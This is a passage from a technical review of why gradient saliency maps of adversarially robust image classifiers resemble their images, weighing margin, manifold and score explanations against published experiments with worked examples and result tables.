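‖J_i‖² + ‖b_i‖² ≤ a

at every training image, for some fixed limit a, the one with the lowest training loss is normal-aligned. The reason is Pythagoras' theorem. A part of J_i orthogonal to x_i uses up some of the permitted norm without changing the logits, so the classifier can drop it and spend that norm on lowering the loss.

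This reasoning requires a loss that would fall further if the norm could grow. Cross-entropy always meets this condition, but squared error may not. Suppose the target output at (4, 3) is 1. The aligned gradient (0.16, 0.12) reaches it with a squared length of 0.04. If the limit is 1, the gradient (0.46, −0.28) is also allowed and also gives zero loss, although its cosine with the image is only 0.37. The published proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the classifier uses the whole permitted norm. Penalizing the norm instead of limiting it avoids the problem, since any part of the gradient orthogonal to the image increases the penalty.

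With cross-entropy and ten classes, the best gradient is 3γx for the correct logit and −γx/3 for each of the others, where γ > 0. These gradients sum to zero, which removes the ambiguity of single-logit maps, because a shift common to all the logits would raise the penalty. Each logit's gradient is then the average of its differences from all ten logits' gradients.

A penalty needs to limit the offset as well as the Jacobian. Otherwise, a network with biases can incur less penalty by producing its logit differences through the offset. This may be why the bias term grew in the strongly penalised MNIST networks of Etmann and colleagues. Walker and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 MNIST digits with adversarial training, weight decay and a Jacobian penalty. A strong penalty drove the Jacobians to zero and severely reduced performance, so it removed the useful part of the gradient along with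 the misaligned part.

### When is an aligned classifier robust?

By Theorem 2, the classifier from Theorem 1 has the largest possible local robustness, which is defined as the margin of the classifier's affine approximation at a training image. The maximum is ‖x‖ + λ, as in a linear classifier, where λ limits the ratio of offset to gradient length. A classifier reaches this maximum only if its gradient is aligned with the image and its offset is at that limit.

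The classifier from Theorem 1 meets the first requirement, but it meets the second only if λ = 1/‖x‖. Its norm limit treats the offset as the weight of an extra pixel of value 1, so the ratio of offset to gradient length is always 1/‖x‖. At (4, 3) this gives a margin of 5 + 0.2 = 5.2. If λ is 1, an affine model with weights (4, 3) and an offset of 5 has a margin of 6. Theorem 2 is therefore correct as stated if λ = 1/‖x‖ or if the network has no biases. For any other λ, the weaker statement that no affine model reaches the maximum without an aligned gradient still holds.

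Alignment alone guarantees very little. Walker and colleagues show that normal-aligned networks exist by constructing one with a hidden unit for each training image x_i. For images of length 1, unit i has weights x_i and bias −(1 + m_i)/2, where m_i is the largest inner product of x_i with another training image. Only x_i activates unit i among the training images, so the gradient at x_i is exactly parallel to x_i.

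Suppose that m_i is 0.9. The bias is −0.95 and the unit's output at x_i is 0.05, so producing a logit of 1 takes an output weight of 20. The cosine is 1, but the margin is tiny, because a step of 0.05 towards the origin switches the unit off and makes all the logits equal. The nearest other training image is about 0.45 away. This network is far from the optimum of Theorem 1, since the squares of its weight and offset add up to 761, while 0.5 would be enough to produce the same logit.

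The constructed network also gives equal logits to any new image that is not very similar to a training image, and it fits random labels as easily as correct ones. Normal alignment at the training images therefore does not imply accuracy or readable maps on new images.

### Augmentation, model size and tables of data

In a normal-aligned network, two training images that are not parallel cannot share an affine region unless the Jacobian there is zero. The region has only one Jacobian, and a nonzero row cannot be a multiple of both images. The network therefore needs at least as many regions as it has training images pointing in different directions. Adding slightly shifted or rotated copies of the images should make alignment harder, and adding units should make it easier.

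Walker and colleagues tested the first prediction on 2,000 MNIST digits. They measured the average absolute cosine between each image and the direction in which the logits change fastest. Alignment fell as they rotated the digits by up to 30 degrees, shifted them by up to 20 per cent and added more noise. This supports the prediction, but the added noise makes the result harder to interpret because noise should remove misaligned components. Testing the three changes separately would show whether the rotations and shifts caused the fall.

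To test the second prediction, they adversarially trained wide residual networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. For a given amount of data, larger networks were more aligned. But the larger networks may also have been more robust, in which case the margin explanation would predict the same trend.

These results make normal alignment an unlikely explanation for readable maps on ImageNet, where training images are plentiful and usually augmented. Etmann and colleagues found inner products centred near zero there, whereas a normal-aligned network trained with cross-entropy would have a positive inner product at every correctly classified training image.

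Tables of measurements are closer to the sparse case, because their columns differ in meaning and scale and there are often few examples. Walker and colleagues used recursive feature machines, which are kernel classifiers that repeatedly reweight the input features according to the classifier's gradients. They initialized the weighting with the data's covariance matrix instead of the identity matrix. The results below are averaged over a collection of tabular datasets.

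| Initial weighting | Normal alignment | Successful attacks (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix | 0.31 | 71.6 | 84.9 |
| Covariance matrix | 0.38 | 68.3 | 83.2 |

The attack rate counts only examples that the classifier got right before the attack. Multiplying the averages gives a rise in accuracy under attack from about 24 to about 26 per cent. The covariance matrix gives more weight to directions in which the data vary widely, so less boundary tilting would explain the gain equally well. On a second collection of 51 tasks, a mixture of the two matrices or the covariance matrix alone beat the identity matrix in a third of cases, improving validation error by an average of 5.27 per cent. Some of this improvement could be due to choosing the best of five settings for each task.

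### GrokAlign and delayed generalisation

Some networks reach full training accuracy long before their test accuracy rises, a delay known as grokking. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) proposed shortening this delay by penalizing the Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian. The method estimates the norm from random combinations of the Jacobian's rows, which takes less compute than calculating the whole matrix.

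In 2026, Walker and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty over ten random initialisations per task. In the XOR task, the label is the product of two of the 40,000 inputs. In the parity task, the label depends on whether the sum of the first three of 40 bits is odd or even.

| Task | Epochs without penalty | Epochs with penalty | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 148 | 97 | 1.5 |
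| Parity | 2,000 | 101 | 19.8 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 2,070 | 329 | 6.3 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 1,170 | 6.5 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 166 | 1.6 |

The MNIST networks started with all their weights multiplied by 4. They had four weight matrices and no biases, so their initial Jacobians were 4⁴ = 256 times as large as usual. If delayed generalisation comes partly from what remains of this initialisation, penalising the Jacobian directly should remove it faster than weight decay does. The speed-ups fit this explanation, but they don't show that alignment is the reason the penalty helps.

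The 2025 paper made the stronger claim that alignment is "the cause of grokking". Its theorems covered only cross-entropy and squared error, required zero offsets at the training images, and proved optimal robustness only among Jacobians of rank one, whose rows are all multiples of a single vector. In one experiment, Walker and colleagues prevented an MNIST network from generalising by keeping the Jacobian's norm high during training, but this changes the length of the gradients as well as their direction.

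Some of their other results count against the claim. The penalty sped up a one-layer transformer learning modular addition only when they fixed its embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers. They suggest that the transformer normally learns an algorithm for addition rather than a way of classifying examples. They also tried a form of adversarial training that adds noise to the inputs in proportion to training accuracy. On MNIST with cross-entropy, it made the network generalise slightly earlier but left the cosines between images and Jacobian rows almost unchanged, at −0.25 to 0.27 compared with −0.25 to 0.28 in ordinary training. GrokAlign widened the range to between −0.51 and 0.48.

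The XOR task is a clearer counterexample. Each input has two informative values of 1 or −1 and 39,998 irrelevant values of 0.05 or −0.05. The informative part has length 1.41 and the whole input has length 10.1. If a network has learned the rule perfectly and ignores the irrelevant values, its gradient can therefore have a cosine of at most 0.14 with the input. A gradient fully aligned with the input would have 98 per cent of its squared length on the irrelevant values.

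The 2026 paper replaces the causal claim with a narrower one, that alignment is characteristic of models trained on sparse data. It extends the theorem on training loss to other convex losses and nonzero offsets, drops the rank-one assumption from the robustness theorem, and adds the condition that each example's loss can change independently.

### Centroids

In 2025, Walker and colleagues tracked alignment mainly through the sum of the Jacobian's rows, which takes less computation than the whole matrix. They call this sum the centroid because, in a ReLU network, it helps describe the geometry of the affine region around the image. A network is centroid-aligned if the centroid at each training image is a multiple of that image.

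Every normal-aligned network is centroid-aligned, but with cross-entropy, centroid alignment can be an empty condition because the best gradients from Theorem 1 can add up to zero. The centroid is then zero and has no direction. Walker and colleagues acknowledged this in 2026 and instead looked for centroid alignment in the maps from intermediate layers to the output.

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use the centroid as a saliency map. In their example, the centroid of a standard ConvNeXt image classifier shows some features of the photograph. Averaging the centroid over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, makes these features clearer, and the averaged map of an adversarially trained ConvNeXt is clearer still.

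Their description of the map as faithful to the network is doubtful for a softmax classifier, because the centroid is a sum of single-logit gradients and has the same ambiguity as those gradients.

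## Does a gradient that resembles the image explain the decision?

A saliency map can resemble its image without being faithful, that is, without marking the pixels the decision depends on. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the image. For example, if the logit difference is 0.5 − relu(1 − x₁), where x₁ is the value of one pixel, its gradient is zero at x₁ = 2, although setting x₁ to 0 changes the label.

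### What alignment leaves out

Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. Alignment divides the inner product of the image and the gradient by the gradient's length. Black MNIST pixels add nothing to the inner product, but the gradient's values at those pixels still add to its length. A gradient that highlights a missing stroke therefore has lower alignment, even when the stroke's absence decides the label.

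Suppose a 0 and an 8 differ only in a crossbar and are represented by three pixels each, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The linear classifier with the largest margin has the logit difference 0.5 − x₃ and the gradient (0, 0, −1), which is nonzero only at the pixel that determines the class. Both images lie 0.5 from the boundary, but the alignment is 1 for the 8 and zero for the 0. Encoding black as −1 instead of 0 makes the alignment 1 for both.

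Alignment also depends on the colour space. A linear change of colour space leaves the inner product of image and gradient unchanged, because the gradient changes inversely to the image, but it can change their lengths. For example, if the image is (4, 3) and the gradient is (3, 4), doubling the scale of the first value changes the image to (8, 3) and the gradient to (1.5, 4). The inner product is still 24, but the cosine falls from 0.96 to 0.66.

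A saliency map can also be sharp but have little to do with the decision. This can happen with Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at every layer on the way back to the image. Kim and colleagues warn about this method based on a 2018 proof by Nie and colleagues, which also covers a related method, Deconvolution.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) cites earlier checks in which researchers randomised a network's weights or training labels. Plain gradients changed, while Guided Backpropagation gave much the same maps. But a map that depends on the network may not mark the pixels that drive its decision. Hooker and colleagues (2019) found that the gradients of standard networks ranked pixels by importance no better than chance.

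### Removing pixels and retraining

In a test called remove-and-retrain, Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels of every image by a map, replaced the highest-ranked ones with a constant and trained a new network on the altered images. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the new network's accuracy should fall sharply. Without retraining, accuracy might fall simply because the network has never seen images with blank patches. Keep-and-retrain replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so with a good map accuracy should fall only slightly.

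Kim and colleagues applied both tests to CIFAR-10 networks they had trained against attacks of increasing strength. They ranked pixels by the loss gradient, or by the product of image and loss gradient, and replaced 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of them. For each fraction they averaged the accuracy of three new networks. They scored each ranking by comparing the area above the accuracy curve (for removal) or below it (for keeping) with the area for a random ranking. A score of zero means the ranking did no better than a random one.

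The Euclidean attacks used in training ranged in size from 0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.08. Kim and colleagues give the ℓ∞ range as 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.002. The 0.4 is probably a misprint for 0.04, which would give 21 networks, as in the Euclidean series.

Scores rose strongly with the strength of the attack used in training, except under keep-and-retrain for the plain loss gradient of networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. At a given accuracy, ℓ2-trained networks were better at identifying the most important pixels, and ℓ∞-trained networks were better at identifying the least important. This fits the linear theory, in which training against ℓ∞ attacks pushes the weights of weak pixels to zero, while training against ℓ2 attacks leaves every useful pixel some weight.

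The product of image and gradient scored higher than the gradient alone. Kim and colleagues argue that the product estimates a pixel's whole contribution, which is what removal tests measure, while the gradient estimates only the effect of a small change. The pixel encoding may also have raised the product's score. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the product was small at mid-grey pixels. If the replacement constant was also close to mid-grey, replacing those pixels barely changed the image.

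The networks with the highest scores were also the least accurate on unperturbed images, with the same exception. A robust network's map may be more faithful, but it explains the decisions of a less accurate network. It cannot replace a standard network's map, because the standard network may rely on different pixels.

Both tests measure how useful the pixels are to a new network, which may not use the same pixels as the original. The pattern of replaced pixels can also reveal the class. If a map traces the outline of a horse, a new network could recognise the horse from the shape of the blank area. This would inflate the keep-and-retrain scores of robust networks, whose maps follow outlines. Under remove-and-retrain, the same effect would lower their scores by keeping accuracy high, so it cannot explain why those scores rose too.

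Shah and colleagues changed the test to compare the two ends of the ranking. They trained one network on only the top k per cent of pixels and another on only the bottom k per cent, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative result means the pixels with the largest gradients are less useful than those with the smallest. They used the gradient of the predicted class's logit and report that the loss gradient gives similar results.

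For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40 per cent. For standard fully connected networks, it was positive on house numbers but no better than chance on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarially trained networks had mostly positive differences on all four datasets, and stronger attacks in training made the differences larger.

### A block that carries no information

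Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network uses in ordinary photographs, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains the same square pattern of lines in every image. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

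Standard and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly. Blanking the null block changed almost no predictions, so the networks were using the digit. The standard networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that a standard network's gradient also marks places where other images have their digit, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The gradients of standard networks then highlighted only the digit.

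The leaked part of the gradient is accurate, because adding faint strokes to the null block would change the logit. But anyone who reads the map as a list of the pixels that produced the current decision will draw the wrong conclusion.

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified problem. Each input consists of d blocks, and the signal is in one of the first d/2, chosen at random. They study networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer, for which gradient descent, if it converges, reaches a "max-margin" classifier. At least one such classifier has a loss gradient of the same length in each of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the others. "Margin" here means the smallest logit difference the network achieves with weights of a fixed size, not the distance to the decision boundary. The theorem therefore does not show that classifiers with large margins in the usual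 sense have leaky gradients.

In the smallest version of this problem, an input has ten values, and all but one are zero. The nonzero value is 1 or −1, appears in one of the first five positions, and determines the label. Standard networks put equal weight on all five positions, while a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.35 highlighted only the position of the nonzero value.

How adversarial training suppresses leakage is a question that Shah and colleagues leave open, but in this small problem the margin suggests an answer. With a weight of 1 on each of the five positions, the logit difference at (1, 0, …, 0) is 1 and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is 5, so the ℓ∞ margin is 0.2. An attack of size 0.35 can therefore change every label, and no other linear classifier has a margin above 0.2 on all the inputs. Consider instead the logit difference

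f(x) = Σ_{j≤5} [relu(x_j − 0.5) − relu(−x_j − 0.5)]

This function ignores values between −0.5 and 0.5. Its ℓ∞ margin is 0.5, and its gradient is nonzero only where the signal is. Robust training thus rules out a classifier that keeps equal weights all the way to the boundary, although a network's gradient could still have equal weights at the input and change farther away.

In the ten-value problem, resemblance and faithfulness coincide because the signal is the only nonzero part of the input. On BlockMNIST they conflict, because a gradient parallel to the whole image would also include the null pattern, which the robust networks' gradients leave out. If the two blocks have equal norms, a gradient that copies the digit exactly and is zero elsewhere has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the image. The robust gradients are therefore more faithful than a gradient perfectly aligned with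 the image would be.

### Stability under small changes

A faithful map should change little between two nearly identical images that the network treats alike. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tested this in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, using Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. They compared standard training, ℓ∞ adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra layer that blurs the network's early feature maps. Their plain maps showed the gradient of the predicted class's logit.

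The stability of the saliency maps under input noise was measured by adding Gaussian noise that did not change the prediction and computing the structural similarity of the maps before and after. Adversarial training made the maps more similar on all three datasets, and blurring increased the similarity further.

The second measure, relative output stability, compares changes in the map φ with changes in the logits z. It is the largest value of

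‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

over nearby images x′ with the same predicted class, where the division by φ(x) is entry by entry. Lower values are better. The table gives the results for plain gradients, averaged over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. The Gini index measures sparsity. The last column gives the result of a removal test without retraining, which fills in the removed pixels from their neighbours. Higher values there mean a more faithful map.

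| Dataset | Training | Gini index | Relative output stability | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | standard | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial, blurred | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial, blurred | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
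| ImageNette | standard | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | adversarial | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | adversarial, blurred | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on every dataset but worsened relative output stability. The differences on ImageNette were small, perhaps because the adversarially trained network there was hardly robust, with 12.2 per cent accuracy under attack.

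Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a robust network's map can fluctuate even when its outputs barely change. Their measure does not establish this, because it divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, and adversarial training is partly meant to keep the logits steady. The ratio can therefore worsen while the map becomes steadier. Suppose a small change to an image alters a standard network's map by 30 per cent and its logits by 0.3, a ratio of 1. If the same change alters a robust network's map by only 12 per cent and its logits by 0.1, the ratio is 1.2.

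Sparsity also raises the ratio. The ratio divides entry by entry, so an entry that grows from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one that grows from 1 to 2, and sparse maps have many tiny entries. Reporting how much the map itself changes over the same nearby images would be more informative.

To explain stability, Bhusal and colleagues analyse a one-layer model f(x) = H(⟨w, x⟩), whose gradient is H′(⟨w, x⟩)w. Between x and x′, this gradient changes by at most

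sup|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

so a less curved H gives a more stable gradient. But every gradient of this model is a multiple of w. Only its length and sign can vary, so the bound has no bearing on changes in the pattern that a viewer sees.

They also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a five-point scale. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for standard training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with blurring. Average ratings of trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. The participants could not check whether a map was correct, so these ratings measure how convincing the maps look. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training alone did not improve faithfulness in the removal test.

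### Image-like maps from standard networks

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, obtain image-like maps from ordinary pretrained networks without retraining them. Readable maps are therefore weaker evidence for the margin explanation than they would be if only robust training produced them.

They write a network's output for an image x as W(x)x plus a constant, where W(x) is a matrix. If the vector u selects one logit, they call W(x)ᵀu the pullback of u. For layers such as LayerNorm and attention, the pullback differs from the gradient because it treats the layer's matrix as fixed, even though that matrix depends on x. For ReLU and max pooling, the two are identical, so the pullback of a standard ReLU network is as noisy as its gradient.

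To get clearer maps, they soften these layers on the backward pass only. A ReLU with input t normally multiplies the backward signal by 1 if t is positive and by 0 if it is negative. They replace this with a smooth factor such as Φ(t/0.6), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A unit with t = −0.3 then passes 31 per cent of the signal instead of none. Max pooling similarly passes some of the signal to values close to the largest. The forward pass is unchanged, so the predictions and the decision boundary are too.

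A two-pixel example shows what softening can do. Let the logit difference be

f(x) = relu(x₁ − 1) + relu(x₂ − 3.1) − 2

At (4, 3) the second unit is barely off, so the gradient is (1, 0) and its cosine with the image is 0.8. The softened map is about (1, 0.43), with a cosine of 0.97. Computing the alignment from this map instead of the gradient raises it from 4 to 4.86. The margin stays at 1 because the classifier has not changed.

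Satkiewicz and colleagues tested softened maps on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, a VGG network and the vision transformer PVT. They replaced the gradient with the pullback in four explanation methods and compared the results on five measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. The pullback did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and the gradient in seven, while the other seven were inconclusive. On the ResNet-50, a measure of how badly a map predicts the effect of perturbations fell from 83.3 to 6.0. The gradient is already exact for tiny perturbations, so the improvement must come from larger ones.

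They also added features of a chosen class to an image by changing it in several steps along the softened map, which they recomputed at each step. Ten steps added ostrich necks, eyes and beaks to photographs without ostriches, while ten steps along the gradient mostly added noise. The ability to add recognizable features this way had seemed characteristic of robust networks.

These drawings may depend less on the chosen class than they appear to. One check compares the drawing for one class with the drawing for another class picked at random, where lower similarity indicates more dependence on the class. On the ResNet-50, the average similarity was 0.212 with pullback steps and 0.002 with gradient steps. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the similarity arises because different classes share visual features. That is plausible, but some of it could come from the image itself, as with Guided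 Backpropagation. Randomising the network's weights and repeating the procedure would help separate these explanations.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, raise a more general objection to smoothing a map after training. They argue that the smoothed map describes a smoother substitute for the network, not the network itself. They measure the "explanation gap" between the network and its substitute as the difference in the average spatial frequency of their maps. This measure is rather crude, since two maps can have the same average frequency but mark different pixels.

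Mehrpanah and colleagues instead changed the network itself by training it with a smoothed ReLU. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, more smoothing lowered the average frequency of the plain gradients. The resulting maps are less noisy but are still exact gradients of the network that makes the decisions. If these networks have no larger margins than ordinary ones, a smooth gradient does not require a large margin. However, a smooth gradient need not resemble the image.

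Softened pullbacks produce image-like maps from standard networks with small margins, so a network does not need a large margin to yield such a map. This does not refute the margin explanation, which is about the gradient. Alignment is linked to the linearized margin only because the inner product of the image and the gradient equals the logit minus its bias term. A softened map generally lacks this property, so the distance to the boundary cannot be inferred from its alignment. The network of Chan and colleagues is stronger evidence that a large margin is unnecessary, because it has readable gradients but almost no robustness.

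A large margin might still contribute indirectly to softened maps. Satkiewicz and colleagues justify the softening as an approximation to the average pullback over images near x. In a ReLU network, that average is the gradient of a smoothed classifier, as with SmoothGrad, and the smoothed classifier may have larger margins than the original. The approximation assumes that the inputs to different units vary independently around x, which is doubtful in a deep network. To test whether margins contribute, one could average the network's outputs over noisy copies of each image, measure the resulting classifier's margins, and compare its gradients with the softened maps.

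## What does the margin view predict that manifold and score views do not?

The margin, manifold and score views all predict readable gradients in robust classifiers, so readable maps alone cannot show which view is right. Their predictions differ in cases such as images of equal norm, irrelevant backgrounds and very strong robust training.

### Sensitivity off the data surface

At an image on the data surface, the directions in which one can move slightly and stay on the surface form the tangent space. A gradient g splits into a part g_on in this space and a part g_off perpendicular to it. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very weak Gaussian noise u,

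‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖² = E(f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / E(f(x + u) − f(x))²

where E is an average over the noise and u_off is the part of u perpendicular to the surface. Weak noise changes the output by ⟨g, u⟩. If the noise has variance σ² per pixel, the average square of this change is σ²‖g‖², of which the perpendicular noise contributes σ²‖g_off‖². For example, if the surface runs along the first pixel and g is (3, 4), both ratios are 16/25 = 0.64.

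If a network is much less sensitive to off-surface noise than to noise in general, its gradient lies mostly along the surface, and the converse also holds. This follows from algebra alone, as does the equality of margin and alignment in a linear classifier. It doesn't explain why robust training should reduce sensitivity off the surface more than along it.

Srinivas and colleagues base their answer on gradient penalties. The two parts of the gradient, g_on and g_off, are perpendicular, so the penalty λ‖g‖² equals λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖². The output has to change along the surface to separate the classes, so shrinking g_on raises the training loss, but shrinking g_off does not. Walker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sparse data, replacing the tangent space with the line through the image and the origin.

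*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that for any classifier, one can find others that give the same outputs on the data manifold but have different gradients perpendicular to the manifold. For example, if x₂ is zero in all the data, the logit differences x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ are equal on every image, but the second has a margin about a hundred times smaller. Large margins rule out such a gradient, so the margin and manifold explanations agree on this point.

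An argument in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) leads to the opposite conclusion. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero along the surface. If the loss is constant there, its gradient must be perpendicular to the surface. This argument probably describes standard networks better than robust ones. Suppose the logit difference must rise from −5 to 5 over a path of length 10 between two classes. A standard network can make the whole change in a short, steep stretch and stay flat elsewhere. A penalty on the average squared slope favours a slope of 1 along the entire path, so each image has some gradient along the surface.

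Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of the gradient is tangent to the data surface. They trained a generative network on MNIST and used it to produce new digits from 10 numbers each, so they knew the exact surface in the 1,024-pixel space. For the gradient of the predicted class's logit, the tangent share of the length, ‖g_on‖/‖g‖, averaged 0.31 in a standard network and 0.68 in one trained against ℓ2 attacks. A random vector would have a ratio of about √(10/1024) ≈ 0.10. The improvement is large, but about 54 per cent of the robust gradient's squared length still lies off the surface.

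The ratio started at the random level, rose quickly early in training, and then fell as the standard network fitted the labels more closely. ℓ2 adversarial training prevented this fall. Leftover initial weights are an unlikely cause of the fall, because their contribution does not grow during training. Boundary tilting explains it better, since a network can fit the labels more closely by gradually using directions in which the data vary little.

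Bordt and colleagues also tested whether people prefer gradients along the surface. When asked which better highlighted the object in CIFAR-10 images, participants chose the product of image and gradient 217 times and the plain gradient 36 times. The average tangent ratio was 0.43 for the product and 0.27 for the plain gradient. But the product contains the image itself, which could explain the preference regardless of the surface. In a test on digits, participants compared two randomly chosen maps of the same image. They judged the map with the higher ratio to be more structured by 315 choices to 143, although the average ratios were only 0.38 and 0.32.

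A map can have a high ratio without being relevant. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random direction in the tangent space looks structured, although it is unrelated to the network.

### The best possible classifier

A Bayes-optimal classifier knows the true density p(x | i) of each class. With equally common classes, the gradient of its log-probability for class i is

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σ_j p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

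Srinivas and colleagues divide each image's pixels into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which does not. If the distractor contributes the same amount to every class's density gradient, it cancels in this formula. They conclude that the gradient lies on the signal manifold, the class-relevant part of the data surface, and suggest that robust networks have readable saliency maps because they approach this ideal.

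The theorem's definition of a distractor is too weak for its conclusion. It requires only that the distractor have the same distribution in every class. Suppose that each of two pixels is either 1 or −1, plus a little noise, and that the class depends on whether their signs agree. Each pixel alone has the same distribution in both classes, so either one can be called the distractor under this definition. Yet the optimal classifier needs both, and its gradient at (1, 1) has equal entries for the signal and the distractor. The theorem holds if the distractor is also independent of the signal within each class.

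The proof also assumes that every class's density gradient is tangent to the data surface at x, which can fail if the classes lie on separate surfaces. In Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' problem with two concentric spheres, the most robust classifier's gradients are perpendicular to both spheres. The class-difference version of the margin explanation predicts this direction, while the manifold explanation predicts the wrong one.

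### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, a penalty on output changes under noise, and randomized smoothing. They varied the strength of each method and used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They describe three regimes:

- **Weak robustness:** the network is accurate, but it is more sensitive to perturbations off the surface than to equally long ones along it.
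- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** sensitivity off the surface has fallen below sensitivity along it, which has hardly changed, and accuracy is still good.
- **Excessive robustness:** sensitivity along the surface falls too, and accuracy drops steeply.

They also compared the gradients with the score from a diffusion model, using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on another network's activations. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked in the middle regime and then fell. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks showed the same rise and fall on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

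The middle regime is weaker evidence for gradients along the surface than it seems, because the experiment used perturbations of equal length. In the theorem, the off-surface noise is much longer, since it covers 2,944 of the 3,072 dimensions. For small perturbations of equal length, the average squared change in output is proportional to ‖g_on‖²/128 along the surface and ‖g_off‖²/2944 off it. These are equal when g_on has 4.2 per cent of the gradient's squared length, the share expected in a random vector. If half of the squared length lay along the surface, perturbations along it would change the output about 4.8 times as much as off-surface ones. A network can therefore enter the middle regime while its gradient is still almost entirely off the surface.

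If standard networks react more to perturbations off the surface than to equally long ones along it, their gradients should have a smaller share along the surface than a random vector would. But Bordt and colleagues found a slightly larger share on CIFAR-10, with a ratio of 0.27 against about 0.22 for a random vector. This may be because they trained their network on images reconstructed by an autoencoder, which don't vary off the estimated surface. Srinivas and colleagues may also have used perturbations too large for the gradient to predict their effect.

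### Logits as densities

The score explanation treats exp(z_i(x)) as an unnormalised density for images of class i. The softmax probabilities are then what Bayes' rule gives for equally common classes, and the logit gradient ∇z_i(x) is the score ∇log p(x | i) of this implicit density. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, propose that logit gradients look structured when the implicit density is close to the true one.

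To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. One network had an added score-matching term, which fits a density by minimising the average of

trace(∇²z_i) + ½‖∇z_i‖²

where the trace measures the logit's total curvature. Another had a term that pushed the curvature in the opposite direction, and a third had only a gradient penalty. Srinivas and Fleuret then changed random inputs step by step to raise a class's logit, and had a separately trained classifier label the results. The last column shows how often it recognised the intended class.

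| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |
| Reversed curvature term | 74.87 | 16.40 |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but those from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks were smoother. These two networks also had the most readable gradients, and the network with the reversed term had the noisiest.

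The results agree with the score explanation but do not separate it from the effect of a gradient penalty. The score-matching term contains such a penalty, and the penalty alone gave better images than the full term. Srinivas and Fleuret call this surprising and suggest that the penalty fits a density implicitly. A simpler interpretation is that small, smooth gradients are enough for readable maps, and that the reversed score-matching term makes the logits rough. In the standard network, the implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, so its logits did not even roughly match the log-density of the data.

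### Adding the same function to every logit

Training for classification does not determine the implicit densities. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function h(x) to every logit leaves the loss unchanged but turns each single-logit gradient ∇z_i into ∇z_i + ∇h. The differences between logits also stay the same, so the margin ρ, the linearized margin ρ̃ and the binarized alignment α† do not change.

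For two classes with logits ½⟨w, x⟩ and −½⟨w, x⟩, where w = (3, 4), let h be the linear function h(x) = ⟨u, x⟩. At x = (4, 3), different choices of u give the following values.

| u | Gradient of the predicted logit | α | α† | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.5, 2) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| (0, −4) | (1.5, −2) | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
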